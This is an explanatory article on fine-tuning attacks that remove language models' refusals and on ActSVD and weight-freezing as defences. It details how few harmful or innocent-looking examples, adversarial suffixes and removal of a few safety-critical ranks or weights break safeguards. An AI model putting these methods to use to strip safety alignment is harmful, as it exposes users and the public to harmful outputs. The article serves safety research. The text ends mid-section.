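# Freezing safety-critical parts of a language model against fine-tuning attacks: ActSVD and its limits

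## Why would anyone freeze part of a language model?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its abilities are stored in billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers first set by training the model on a huge body of text. At that stage, the model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with fraud. Developers therefore add safety alignment, which is further training that makes the model refuse harmful requests while still helping with others. This training uses sample refusals for the model to imitate and people's ratings of its answers.

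A little more training can remove the refusals, sometimes even when the new data contain nothing harmful. One proposed remedy is to find the weights responsible for the refusals and freeze them, so that later training cannot change them. Wei, Huang and colleagues at Princeton University tested this idea in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They also introduced ActSVD, a method that identifies safety-relevant directions in a layer's output, but they froze individual weights, not those directions.

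### Weights, activations and updates

A language model is a stack of layers, and most of a layer's weights are stored in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Text enters the stack as lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input list h by a weight matrix W, applies a simple fixed function f to each entry, and passes on the result. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write this as y = f(Wh) in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*. The numbers that enter and leave a layer are its activations. They change from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay the same once training ends.

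Fine-tuning starts the training again, on a much smaller set of examples. These are usually prompts paired with the responses that the trainer wants. A loss L measures how improbable the model finds those responses:

L = −Σ log p(response | prompt)

At each step the training program works out how L would change if a given weight w moved slightly, and nudges w the other way. Freezing adds a switch m to that update:

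w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. A weight with m = 1 learns as usual, while a weight with m = 0 keeps its old value, though the model still uses it in every computation. Freezing a whole layer sets m to zero for all the layer's weights. To freeze a direction instead, the training program removes the part of each update that points along that direction, but the individual numbers in the matrix may still change.

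Many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs less memory and compute. LoRA leaves the weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA instead of W. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 LoRA adapter for it holds 131,072, less than one percent as many. In a sense, LoRA already freezes every original weight, but this gives no protection because W + BA can behave quite differently from W. To freeze a layer under LoRA, the trainer has to leave it without an adapter.

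### How little training it takes

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, the demonstration that later papers keep citing, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's paid service. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which anyone can download, on their own machines. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade every response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses with the worst grade, before and after fine-tuning. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

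| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took five update steps on Llama. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had not just memorised a few bad answers. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by members of the same team, interprets this to mean that fine-tuning removed a general guardrail and uncovered harmful behaviour that was already there.

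Qi and colleagues published the paper at ICLR in 2024, and both models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained six open models of 7 to 14 billion weights on a hundred harmful examples each. The share of harmful prompts the models refused fell from at least 91% to at most 6%. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, report that a few training steps also make open models of 32, 70 and 120 billion weights stop refusing. The largest was trained through a company-run service. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes tests on closed frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nearly all of them complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on data that was mostly harmless, with a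 very small harmful share.

The recent evidence on wholly harmless data comes from smaller models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on just 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful prompts it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. This training also damaged the model's general ability, as its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, the model answered only 2.4% of harmful prompts after training on the 100 examples, but 44.8% after training on 5,000. Guo and colleagues leave open whether frontier-scale models are as fragile.

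### Whose data, and whose machine

A defence can work against an accident and fail against an attacker, so the origin of the training data matters a great deal.

In the mildest case, fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals by accident. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that companies have to keep adapting their models to new tasks and knowledge. Each round puts the refusals at risk. Their unprotected Qwen3-4B answered 16.6% of harmful prompts after training on four ordinary tasks in a row. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on school mathematics problems also weakened refusals, though less than harmful data did.

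A customer's data may also contain a few harmful examples that nobody put there on purpose. Lee and colleagues treat this as the realistic case, since a company can simply throw away an adapter trained only on harmful examples. In one of the mixed data sets they tested, five in a hundred examples are harmful. The other 95 teach a task the customer has paid for, and a useful defence has to let the model learn it.

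Someone may also choose fine-tuning data on purpose to remove refusals. Such data can look innocent. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that contained no toxic words and that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. After training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo fully complied with 87.3% of the harmful instructions it was tested on. An attacker can increase the amount of training until the model stops refusing. An attacker who knows how a defence works can also design the training to get around it, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

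Who runs the training matters just as much. On a company's fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data, and the company trains the model on its own machines without releasing the weights. When Qi and colleagues experimented with OpenAI's service, the only training setting they could control was the number of passes through the data. A company that runs such a service can enforce a freeze. It also has reason to want one because it is responsible, possibly legally, for what the customised model produces, as *Safety at One Shot* (2026) notes.

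A freeze cannot bind someone who has downloaded the weights, because it is an instruction in the training program, and whoever runs the program can delete it. For open models, freezing can therefore protect only well-meaning users who leave it on. Stanford HAI argued that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models close to those of open ones. A freeze that worked on these services would widen the difference in risk again.

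### Counting refusals

Most studies in this field report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. The term also covers tests that involve no attack. There are two common ways to decide what counts as an answer.

A quick way to measure whether an attack succeeded is to check the response against a list of refusal phrases. Wei and colleagues gave their models 100 prompts from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful whenever the response lacked the usual wording of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry". Qi and colleagues instead used GPT-4 as a judge. They gave it the request, the response and the company's usage policy, and it graded how far the response served the harmful purpose.

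The phrase list and the judge can disagree on the same responses. For GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on Alpaca, Qi and colleagues found that the list counted 44.55% of responses as successes for the attacker, while the judge counted 31.80%. After training on ten harmful examples, the judge's figure was the higher one, at 88.80% against 76.97%. Their examples show that the list can err in either direction. Asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, one model wrote an article that found no link, but the list counted it as a success for the attacker because it contained no refusal phrase. Another response supplied the harmful instructions, but the list counted it as a refusal because it included the listed word "illegal".

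A phrase list and a judging model can give very different success rates for the same attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one translation-based attack at 96.0% with a phrase list and 2.7% with a judging model. They read the 50 final responses from one of the target models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help. They don't claim that the judge is correct, since that would take human labels for each response. Judges also make mistakes. Antonelli and colleagues found that their judge counted garbled text from overtrained models as successful attacks, which inflated the attack success rate by up to 13 percentage points.

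Fine-tuned models produce many of these in-between responses. Lee and colleagues checked 91,090 responses in two ways, by searching for refusal phrases and by running Llama-Guard, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 responses. In 92% of these disagreements, the response contained no recognisable refusal but Llama-Guard rated it safe. A phrase-based ASR is therefore a better measure of lost refusals than of harm.

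More tries also raise the chance of success. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, 90 tries give about a 60% chance of at least one success.

All this makes it risky to compare figures across studies. Bach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 random examples from Dolly and measured an ASR of 12.7%. Guo and colleagues trained the same model on 100 examples from the same collection and measured 73.6%, but they also used a higher learning rate, more passes through the data and different harmful prompts. The papers don't show how much of the gap each of these explains. Comparing results with and without a freeze within one study is much safer.

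### The case for freezing

Qi and colleagues tried two other defences available to a company that sells fine-tuning. One is to screen the data. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 harmful instructions and 21 of the 100 harmful answers paired with them. Their GPT-4 judge caught all 100 pairs but missed the ten innocent-looking examples. Screening also means inspecting customers' private data, and it has nothing to detect when the data is truly harmless.

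The other defence is to mix sample refusals into the training data. Adding 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of fully harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% before fine-tuning. When the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca instead, adding 500 refusals cut the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning.

Freezing could avoid these problems. The company doesn't have to read the data or predict the attack, and the finished model runs as fast as before. Whether freezing hinders the customer's training depends on how many weights it has to cover. Wei and colleagues found that in Meta's Llama-2 chat models, the safety-critical weights came to about 3% of the total, after setting aside those that matter for general ability. If that 3% is really responsible for the refusals, a company could lock it and leave the other 97% free to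 learn the customer's task. The argument looks strongest for harmless data. Training on mathematics problems, for example, doesn't reward the model for dropping its refusals, so any damage is a side effect that locking the right weights ought to prevent.

But the argument also assumes that training can remove refusals only by changing the weights that carry them, which does not follow from there being few safety-critical weights. Even if a weight is frozen, fine-tuning can change the activations it receives from earlier layers and how later layers use its output. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had marked as safety-critical, fine-tuning still removed the refusals in all but the mildest runs.

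## How does ActSVD mark the safety-relevant parts of a weight matrix?

Freezing the weights that produce a model's refusals requires finding them first. Wei and colleagues scored each weight individually, and they also used ActSVD to split each weight matrix into directions, ranked by how much each one contributes to a layer's output while the model is refusing. Both methods also pick out parts that the model needs for ordinary requests, so each ends with a step that excludes them from the selection.

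### Directions, projections and the SVD

Leaving aside the fixed function f, a layer with weight matrix W turns an input list h into the output list Wh. One can draw an output of two numbers as an arrow on paper, and the same geometry holds for an output of 4,096 numbers. A direction is an arrow u of length one. Multiplying the entries of u by the matching entries of an output y and adding the products gives uᵀy, which measures how far y extends along u. The arrow uuᵀy is the part of y that lies along u.

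Several directions at right angles to one another form the columns of a matrix U, and UUᵀy is the sum of the parts of y along them. The matrix Π = UUᵀ is an orthogonal projection, which keeps the part of an output along the chosen directions and deletes the rest. The matrix I − Π, where I is the identity matrix, does the opposite. For example, with the single direction u = (1, 1)/√2 and the output y = (3, 1), Π keeps (2, 2) and I − Π keeps (1, −1), which add up to y.

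A singular value decomposition (SVD) finds suitable directions for a whole table of outputs. It writes any matrix Z as a sum of simple pieces:

Z = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Every column of the first piece is a multiple of u₁, every column of the second is a multiple of u₂, and so on. The directions u₁, u₂, … are at right angles to one another, and so are v₁, v₂, …. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the sizes of the pieces, and the number of nonzero pieces is the rank of Z. The sum of the squared entries of Z, written ‖Z‖², equals σ₁² + σ₂² + …, so dropping the piece with singular value σ reduces ‖Z‖² by σ².

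### From activations to directions

To apply ActSVD to a weight matrix W, Wei and colleagues run the model on sample prompts with their responses and record the activations that enter W. They put the activations for each response token (a word or piece of a word) in one column of a matrix X. They leave out the prompt tokens because they want to know what matters while the model is responding. The prompt still affects X, since the model computes each token's activations from all the text before it.

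The product WX holds the layer's outputs for the same tokens. ActSVD takes the SVD of this product, keeps the r directions with the largest singular values as the columns of U, and forms a new weight matrix:

Ŵ = UUᵀW

For any input h, the new layer's output is UUᵀ(Wh), which is the old output with everything outside the r directions deleted. Ŵ is the sum of r terms, u₁u₁ᵀW + u₂u₂ᵀW + …, and Wei and colleagues call each term a "rank" of W. Each term is a matrix the same size as W, usually with non-zero entries throughout, so a rank does not correspond to any particular set of individual weights.

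The Llama-2 models have seven such matrices in each block of layers. Wei and colleagues work through the blocks in order, altering each block's seven matrices and recomputing its outputs before moving to the next, so the activations recorded for later blocks reflect the earlier changes. Ranking and removing directions in Llama-2-7b-Chat took about half an hour on a single Nvidia A100 processor. *LSSF* (2026), a later safety method modelled on ActSVD, standardises the outputs first and replaces the exact SVD with a faster randomised approximation.

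### Why no other matrix of the same rank does better

Among all matrices Ŵ of rank r or less, UUᵀW minimizes ‖WX − ŴX‖², the squared difference from the original layer's output on the calibration data. The proof uses the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, under which no matrix of rank r or less is closer to Z than the sum of the first r pieces of Z's SVD. The squared error of that sum is the total of σ² over the dropped pieces.

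Let Z = WX, and let M be any weight matrix of rank r or less. The columns of MX are combinations of the columns of M, so MX also has rank r or less. By the theorem, the squared error ‖Z − MX‖² is at least the sum of the dropped σ².

The matrix UUᵀW reaches this minimum. Its rank is at most r because U has only r columns. Its output on the calibration data is UUᵀWX, which equals UUᵀZ. Since the directions are at right angles to each other, UUᵀ leaves the first r pieces of Z unchanged and turns the others into zero. The output is therefore the sum of the first r pieces, so the error equals the minimum.

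The theorem's guarantee covers only one layer's output on the calibration tokens. If those tokens never use some input, other weight matrices can match that output equally well. The error also counts every output number equally, whether or not later layers use it to produce a refusal, so a direction can rank at the top simply because it is large in any English text.

### A worked example

For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs could have the weight matrix W = diag(2, 1), with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its first output is twice the first input, and its second output equals the second input. The two output directions are e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1).

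Plain SVD uses only the weights. The singular values of W are 2 and 1, so e₁ ranks highest. Now suppose the calibration data consist of two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 4), so that X = diag(1, 4) and the second input is far more active than the first. The outputs are then WX = diag(2, 4), with singular values 4 and 2, so ActSVD ranks e₂ highest.

Suppose we can keep only one direction. Keeping e₂ gives Ŵ = diag(0, 1) and the outputs diag(0, 4). This loses the entry 2, so the squared error is 4. Keeping e₁ gives the outputs diag(2, 0) and loses the entry 4, so the squared error is 16, four times as large.

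### How ActSVD differs from ASVD and FWSVD

Engineers had already used SVD to compress language models, because a low-rank matrix can be stored as two thin matrices that take less memory. They too had to decide which directions to keep.

Plain SVD of the weights is also a poor way to choose which parts matter in real models. In *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (2022), Hsu, Hua and colleagues tested it on BERT, an older language model, which they had trained to judge how similar two sentences are. They sorted the singular values of each layer into ten groups by size and removed one group at a time. Removing the group with the smallest values hurt the model about as much as removing the group with the second-largest values.

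Hsu and colleagues responded with FWSVD (Fisher-weighted SVD), which scales the weights by their importance before decomposing them. They measure a weight's importance by its Fisher information, which they estimate by averaging the squared gradient (∂L/∂w)² over the training data. An SVD with a separate importance for each weight generally has no exact formula, so they give all the weights attached to the same input a shared importance, the sum of their individual values. They multiply each weight by the square root of its shared importance, run an ordinary SVD and undo the scaling.

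*ASVD* (activation-aware SVD; Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2023) aims to minimise the same output error as ActSVD, but does so by scaling the weights before decomposing them. It multiplies the weights attached to each input by that input's average absolute activation, raised to an adjustable power. In symbols, it decomposes WS, where S is a diagonal matrix of these scaling factors, then multiplies the result by the inverse of S.

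A diagonal S scales each input separately, so it doesn't account for inputs that cancel each other out. Suppose a layer's outputs are h₁ − h₂ and h₃, and the calibration tokens have activations (3, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first output is zero for both tokens, but ASVD ranks its direction highest because h₁ and h₂ are large on average. Keeping only that direction loses the layer's entire output on these tokens. ActSVD decomposes WX, where the inputs have already cancelled, so keeping only its top direction preserves the second output with no error.

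Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-LLM*, give an example in which dropping ASVD's smallest singular value (0.1) caused an error of 1.1, more than the 0.7 caused by dropping a larger one (0.9). They replaced the diagonal S with a matrix that satisfies SSᵀ = XXᵀ to account for how inputs vary together.

This repair gives the same solution as ActSVD. Since (WS)(WS)ᵀ = WXXᵀWᵀ = (WX)(WX)ᵀ, WS and WX have the same singular values and output directions. Keeping r directions of WS and undoing the scaling gives UUᵀWSS⁻¹ = UUᵀW. Yuan and colleagues later added this choice of S to their method, and *AA-SVD* (2026) calls the solution standard.

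Wang and colleagues used each method to cut 20% of the weights from LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model. The table gives the resulting perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. Wang and colleagues add a correction to SVD-LLM when they compress by 40% or more, but at 20% it gives the same solution as ActSVD would on the same data.

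| Method | What the SVD decomposes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | – | 5.68 |
| Plain SVD | W | 20,061 |
| FWSVD | W scaled by Fisher information | 1,727 |
| ASVD | W scaled by average activations | 11.14 |
| SVD-LLM (same solution as ActSVD) | WS with SSᵀ = XXᵀ | 7.94 |

Activations clearly matter, but the lead over ASVD depends on the text. It was larger on WikiText-2, from which Wang and colleagues had also drawn their 256 calibration samples. On two other collections the lead was very small, with perplexities of 16.22 against ASVD's 16.55 and 15.84 against 15.93. Directions that are exactly optimal for the calibration text may be only slightly better than others on different text, which is a reason for caution when the calibration text is a set of refusals to one kind of prompt.

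*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) reports a similar comparison for refusals, in which up to 1,024 low-ranked components were removed from a model's weight matrices before testing it on AdvBench prompts. With plain SVD, the attack success rate rose sharply once many components were removed, and with ASVD it drifted. An SVD weighted by the covariance of the activations, which also records how inputs vary together, kept the rate between 1.82% and 5.15% throughout.

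The mathematics of ActSVD was not entirely new. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) credits Yu and Wu with a closely related 2023 method that applies principal component analysis to a layer's outputs, which amounts to an SVD after subtracting the average output. *MGAA* (2025) uses the same formula as ActSVD, UUᵀWX, for compression. Wei and colleagues instead ran the decomposition on examples of one behaviour to find and remove the directions behind it.

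### The calibration data

Wei and colleagues built the safety data from the 420 AdvBench prompts that they had not set aside for testing. They gave these prompts to Llama-2-7b-Chat and kept its refusals, which produced 7,220 prompt-refusal pairs, about 17 per prompt. The test prompts don't overlap with these 420, but they come from the same collection and resemble them.

Wei and colleagues prepared two versions of the refusals, one with the whole response and one with only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry". They made the shorter version because these first words strongly influence what the model writes next. The two versions gave similar results when used to isolate individual weights.

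The utility data come from Alpaca-Cleaned. Wei and colleagues searched it for sensitive phrases and removed the safety-related pairs, which left 45,874. They sampled 128 pairs to compute each set of scores or projection, which is less than 2% of the available refusals.

Refusing a request uses many of the same abilities as answering one. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a user asks for five steps to commit fraud. The model has to understand that the request is for a series of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal and harmful, and phrase a polite refusal. Much of this is general language ability, so the directions that support it will also rank high on the safety data. Removing even the top-ranked safety direction badly damaged the model's general ability.

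### Separating safety from utility

Wei and colleagues therefore run ActSVD twice, once on the refusals and once on the ordinary answers. The refusals give a projection Πˢ onto the leading safety directions, and the ordinary answers give a projection Πᵘ onto the leading utility directions. The superscripts are labels, not powers. The safety-critical part of W is then

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW

Πˢ first keeps the part of the layer's output that lies along the leading safety directions. I − Πᵘ then deletes any part of this that lies along the leading utility directions. To remove the safety-critical part, Wei and colleagues replace W with W − ΔW.

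Applying I − Πᵘ last protects utility because it removes any component of ΔW along the protected utility directions. For any given input, W and W − ΔW therefore produce exactly the same output along those directions. This guarantee only holds for one layer at a time. If earlier layers have changed, this layer receives different inputs, and its output along the utility directions may change too.

The paper sets the sizes of the two projections with the numbers rᵘ and rˢ, which count the directions each projection leaves out rather than the ones it keeps. If W has rank R, then Πᵘ has rank R − rᵘ and Πˢ has rank R − rˢ. R is 4,096 in Llama-2-7b-Chat and 5,120 in the 13-billion-weight version. Raising rˢ therefore makes fewer safety directions eligible for removal, and raising rᵘ protects fewer utility directions. One of the paper's settings for the smaller model is rᵘ = 4,000 and rˢ = 4,090,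 so Πᵘ protects the top 96 utility directions and Πˢ selects the top 6 safety directions. The rank of ΔW is at most the smaller of rᵘ and R − rˢ, which here is 6.

To see what the formula does when safety and utility overlap, suppose the calibration tokens in the two-by-two example came from refusals, so that the top safety direction is e₂ and Πˢ = diag(0, 1). Then ΠˢW = diag(0, 1), which keeps the second row of W and replaces the first with zeros.

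If the top utility direction is e₁, it is at right angles to the safety direction, so I − Πᵘ is diag(0, 1) and multiplying by it changes nothing. ΔW is then the whole second row of W. Removing it leaves diag(2, 0), so the layer keeps its utility output but loses all of its safety output.

Now let the top utility direction be (1, 1)/√2, halfway between e₁ and e₂. I − Πᵘ has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and multiplying it by diag(0, 1) gives a ΔW with rows (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5). Before the removal, the token with activations (0, 4) produced the output (0, 4). After it, the token produces (2, 2). Half of the squared length of the safety output, 8 out of 16, remains because that part lies along the utility direction.

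If the top utility direction were e₂ itself, ΔW would be zero, and ActSVD would mark nothing in this layer even though the layer contributes strongly to refusals. ActSVD marks only the part that serves safety and not utility, so a model may need much more than the marked region to refuse.

The formula does not set rᵘ and rˢ, so Wei and colleagues tried a grid of values and reported the pairs that weakened refusals most while preserving accuracy on ordinary tasks. The size of the safety-critical region therefore depends partly on this search. Later researchers have kept the projection, and *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) describes the same formula followed by a step that selects the largest entries of ΔW.

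### Scoring individual weights

For individual weights, Wei and colleagues borrowed two scores from research on pruning, which shrinks a network by setting unimportant weights to zero. They call each weight a "neuron", which other researchers often use to mean one of a layer's outputs. *ConceptPrune* (2024), a study of image generators, uses the clearer term "weight neurons".

The first score, SNIP, estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were set to zero. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, developed it to prune image-recognition networks before training. They imagine multiplying a weight w by a switch c, where c = 1 keeps the weight and c = 0 removes it. The freezing switch m, by contrast, never removes a weight. Removing each weight separately and measuring the loss would take far too long, so they instead calculate how the loss responds when c moves slightly away from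 1, which is w · ∂L/∂w. One forward and one backward pass through the network give this number for all the weights at once.

Wei and colleagues apply the score to a model that has finished training. For the weight in row i and column j of W, they compute

SNIP score = average over the calibration data of |Wᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ|

Here L is the fine-tuning loss for a single example. A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 5 gets a score of 0.1, so removing it should change the loss by about 0.1. This is a linear estimate for one weight at a time, and it can be wrong when many weights are removed together. Taking the absolute value before averaging keeps opposite effects from cancelling. If removing a weight would raise the loss by 0.3 on one refusal and lower it by 0.3 on another, its score is 0.3, not zero.

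The other score, Wanda, measures the effect on the layer's output and needs no gradients. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, define it as the size of a weight times the size of its input:

Wanda score = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Row j of X holds the values of input j for all the calibration tokens, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Wei and colleagues again count only the response tokens. Sun and colleagues included ‖Xⱼ‖ because in large language models a few inputs are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight can matter more than a large one. In the example with W = diag(2, 1) and X = diag(1, 4), the weight of 2 scores 2 and the weight of 1 scores 4, which agrees with ActSVD's ranking.

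A weight's Wanda score equals the change in the layer's output when only that weight is removed, measured as the square root of the squared error. When several weights are removed, the scores can be misleading for the same reason as in ASVD. In the layer whose first output is h₁ − h₂, the weights on h₁ and h₂ score 3 each, but removing both changes nothing on the calibration data. ActSVD accounts for such cancellations.

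Unlike SNIP, ActSVD does not use the loss. Wei and colleagues left out a loss-based ranking of directions because of technical difficulties, such as computing gradients through a projection matrix. In compression research, *Generalized Fisher-Weighted SVD* (2025) presents a decomposition that uses Fisher information to weight both the inputs and the outputs of a layer.

To separate safety from utility, Wei and colleagues score every weight twice, on the refusals and on the ordinary answers. Within each row of a matrix, they collect the top q% of weights by safety score, Sˢ(q), and the top p% by utility score, Sᵘ(p). The safety-critical weights are the set difference:

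S(p, q) = Sˢ(q) − Sᵘ(p)

These are the weights that rank high for safety but not for utility. In a row of 4,096 weights with p = q = 5, about 205 weights are in the top 5% for safety, and any that are also in the top 5% for utility are removed. Across Llama-2-7b-Chat, this setting leaves 2.41% of the weights, so just over half of the top safety weights were also top utility weights. Raising p excludes more utility weights, which shrinks the marked set. With q = 1, raising p from 1 to 2 shrinks it from 0.63% to 0.46% of the weights. As with the directions, Wei and colleagues searched a grid of values for p and q. They used only SNIP for the set difference because it had done slightly better than Wanda in early experiments.

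The row-by-row ranking comes from Sun and colleagues, who found that it works better than ranking a whole layer together for language models, but not for image classifiers. Because weights are ranked within each row, the same share of every row goes on the safety list, even in layers that have little to do with refusals. The shares can differ between layers only after the weights that are also on the utility list are removed.

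The set difference is also cruder than the projection, because it either marks a weight or leaves it out, while the projection can split a direction that safety and utility share. But individual weights are much easier to freeze, since each has its own switch m, while a direction is spread across the whole matrix. Wei and colleagues froze only individual weights because freezing at the rank level "cannot be easily achieved" with the directions ActSVD finds.

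## Do the marked regions really hold the model's safety?

SNIP and ActSVD score parts of a model by how much they contribute while it refuses, but a high score doesn't prove that the model needs those parts to refuse. To test this, Wei and colleagues set the marked weights to zero, or subtracted the marked ranks from each matrix, and then gave the altered models harmful requests. Most of the refusals disappeared. Later researchers asked whether other example prompts would mark the same weights, and whether any directions are specific to safety. Their results weaken the case for one fixed safety region that a company could lock.

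### How Wei and colleagues measured the damage

Wei and colleagues measured ASR on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Llama-2-13b-Chat under three conditions, using the 100 AdvBench prompts they had kept out of the calibration data. In the plain test, the model answered each request once, with its usual system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation). In the suffix test, they added strings of text that an automated search had found to weaken refusals. In the resampling test, they made the choice of words more random, collected five responses to each request and counted the attack as successful if any of the five lacked a refusal. They left out the system prompt in both adversarial tests.

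Resampling makes a high ASR easier to reach. If the model had a 40% chance of answering on each of five independent tries, the ASR would be 0.92.

Utility here is the model's average accuracy on six sets of questions about reading, common sense and school science. The unaltered 7B model scored 0.58. Three of the sets offer two possible answers and the others usually offer four, so guessing would score about 0.38. A fall from 0.58 to 0.51 therefore removes about a third of the model's accuracy above guessing.

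### Removing the marked parts

The table gives some of the best settings from Wei and colleagues' search, all of which exclude the parts that matter most for utility. Before any removal, the models refused nearly all the plain prompts.

| Model | Part removed | ASR, plain prompts | ASR, suffixes | ASR, resampling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
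| 7B | 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 7B | at most 6 ranks per matrix | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 7B | at most 96 ranks per matrix | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 13B | 0.66% of weights | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 13B | 1.72% of weights | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 13B | at most 120 ranks per matrix | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 13B | at most 120 ranks per matrix, less utility protected | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

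The models became vulnerable to the adversarial suffixes before they stopped refusing plain prompts. In the settings that Wei and colleagues list, the 7B model still refused at least 79% of plain prompts after losing less than 1% of its weights, but it answered almost every prompt with a suffix. The suffixes came from a search on 7B models, and none worked on the unaltered 13B model. After losing 0.66% of its weights, the 13B model answered 82% of prompts with suffixes.

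Wei and colleagues had to remove 2% to 3% of the 7B model's weights to break plain refusals as well, and accuracy then fell to between 0.51 and 0.53. Under their phrase-list scoring, nonsense from a damaged model counts as a successful attack, so some of the 0.92 attack success score may reflect lost language ability rather than lost safety.

Removing ranks from the 7B model gave a clearer result. With at most 6 of 4,096 ranks removed from each matrix, the model answered 71% of plain prompts and kept its full accuracy of 0.58. The six accuracy tests only require the model to choose among given answers, so they don't show whether it can still write a coherent page. This is still the paper's best evidence that refusal depends on a small part of the model that other tasks don't need.

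Wei and colleagues put the safety-critical region at about 3% of the weights or 2.5% of the ranks, but the two percentages aren't comparable, because each rank is spread over the whole matrix. The rank result is also small in that a change of rank 6 fits into a LoRA adapter of the same rank, as Wei and colleagues point out, so even fine-tuning that trains very few parameters can make such a change.

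The 13B model kept more of its refusals. In four of the five rank settings that Wei and colleagues list, the attack success rate on plain prompts was 0.30 to 0.41, with accuracy between 0.60 and 0.62. The attack success rate reached 0.91 only in the remaining setting, which protected 720 utility directions per matrix, compared with at least 1,220 in the other four, and accuracy then dropped to 0.52. For this model, ActSVD didn't find a set of ranks that was responsible for most refusals of plain prompts and little else. Either the larger model's refusals share more directions with its other abilities, or the search missed a better setting.

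Both models belong to the same family. Wei and colleagues name this as a limitation and warn that models aligned with other data or methods might behave differently.

### Removing other parts for comparison

Wei and colleagues also removed the top safety parts without first excluding those that also support utility. Removing just the top-ranked safety direction lowered the 7B model's accuracy to 0.38, and removing the weights with the highest SNIP or Wanda scores on the refusals lowered it to about 0.35. Random guessing would score about the same. The model also stopped refusing, but it could no longer write a grammatical sentence, so it couldn't have written a refusal.

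They also ran the opposite test, removing the weights with the lowest safety scores. The 7B model still refused nearly all plain prompts with up to 55% of its weights removed, whereas removing a random 10% pushed accuracy below 0.5 and noticeably weakened refusals. So the scores do help identify which weights refusals depend on.

Removing the least relevant weights or ranks made the 7B model slightly harder to break by resampling. Wei and colleagues suggest that these parts may work against safety. On the 13B model, they saw a slight improvement with SNIP and ActSVD, but removing the weights with the lowest Wanda scores made resampling attacks more successful. Because the improvement depends on the score and the model, it is weak evidence for a general claim that these weights harm safety.

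### Where safety and utility overlap

Each block of a Llama model has four attention matrices, which let a token draw on the tokens before it. The other three matrices belong to the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Wei and colleagues compared the top 5% of weights for safety with the top 5% for utility in every matrix. They divided the number of weights on both lists by the number on at least one:

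overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

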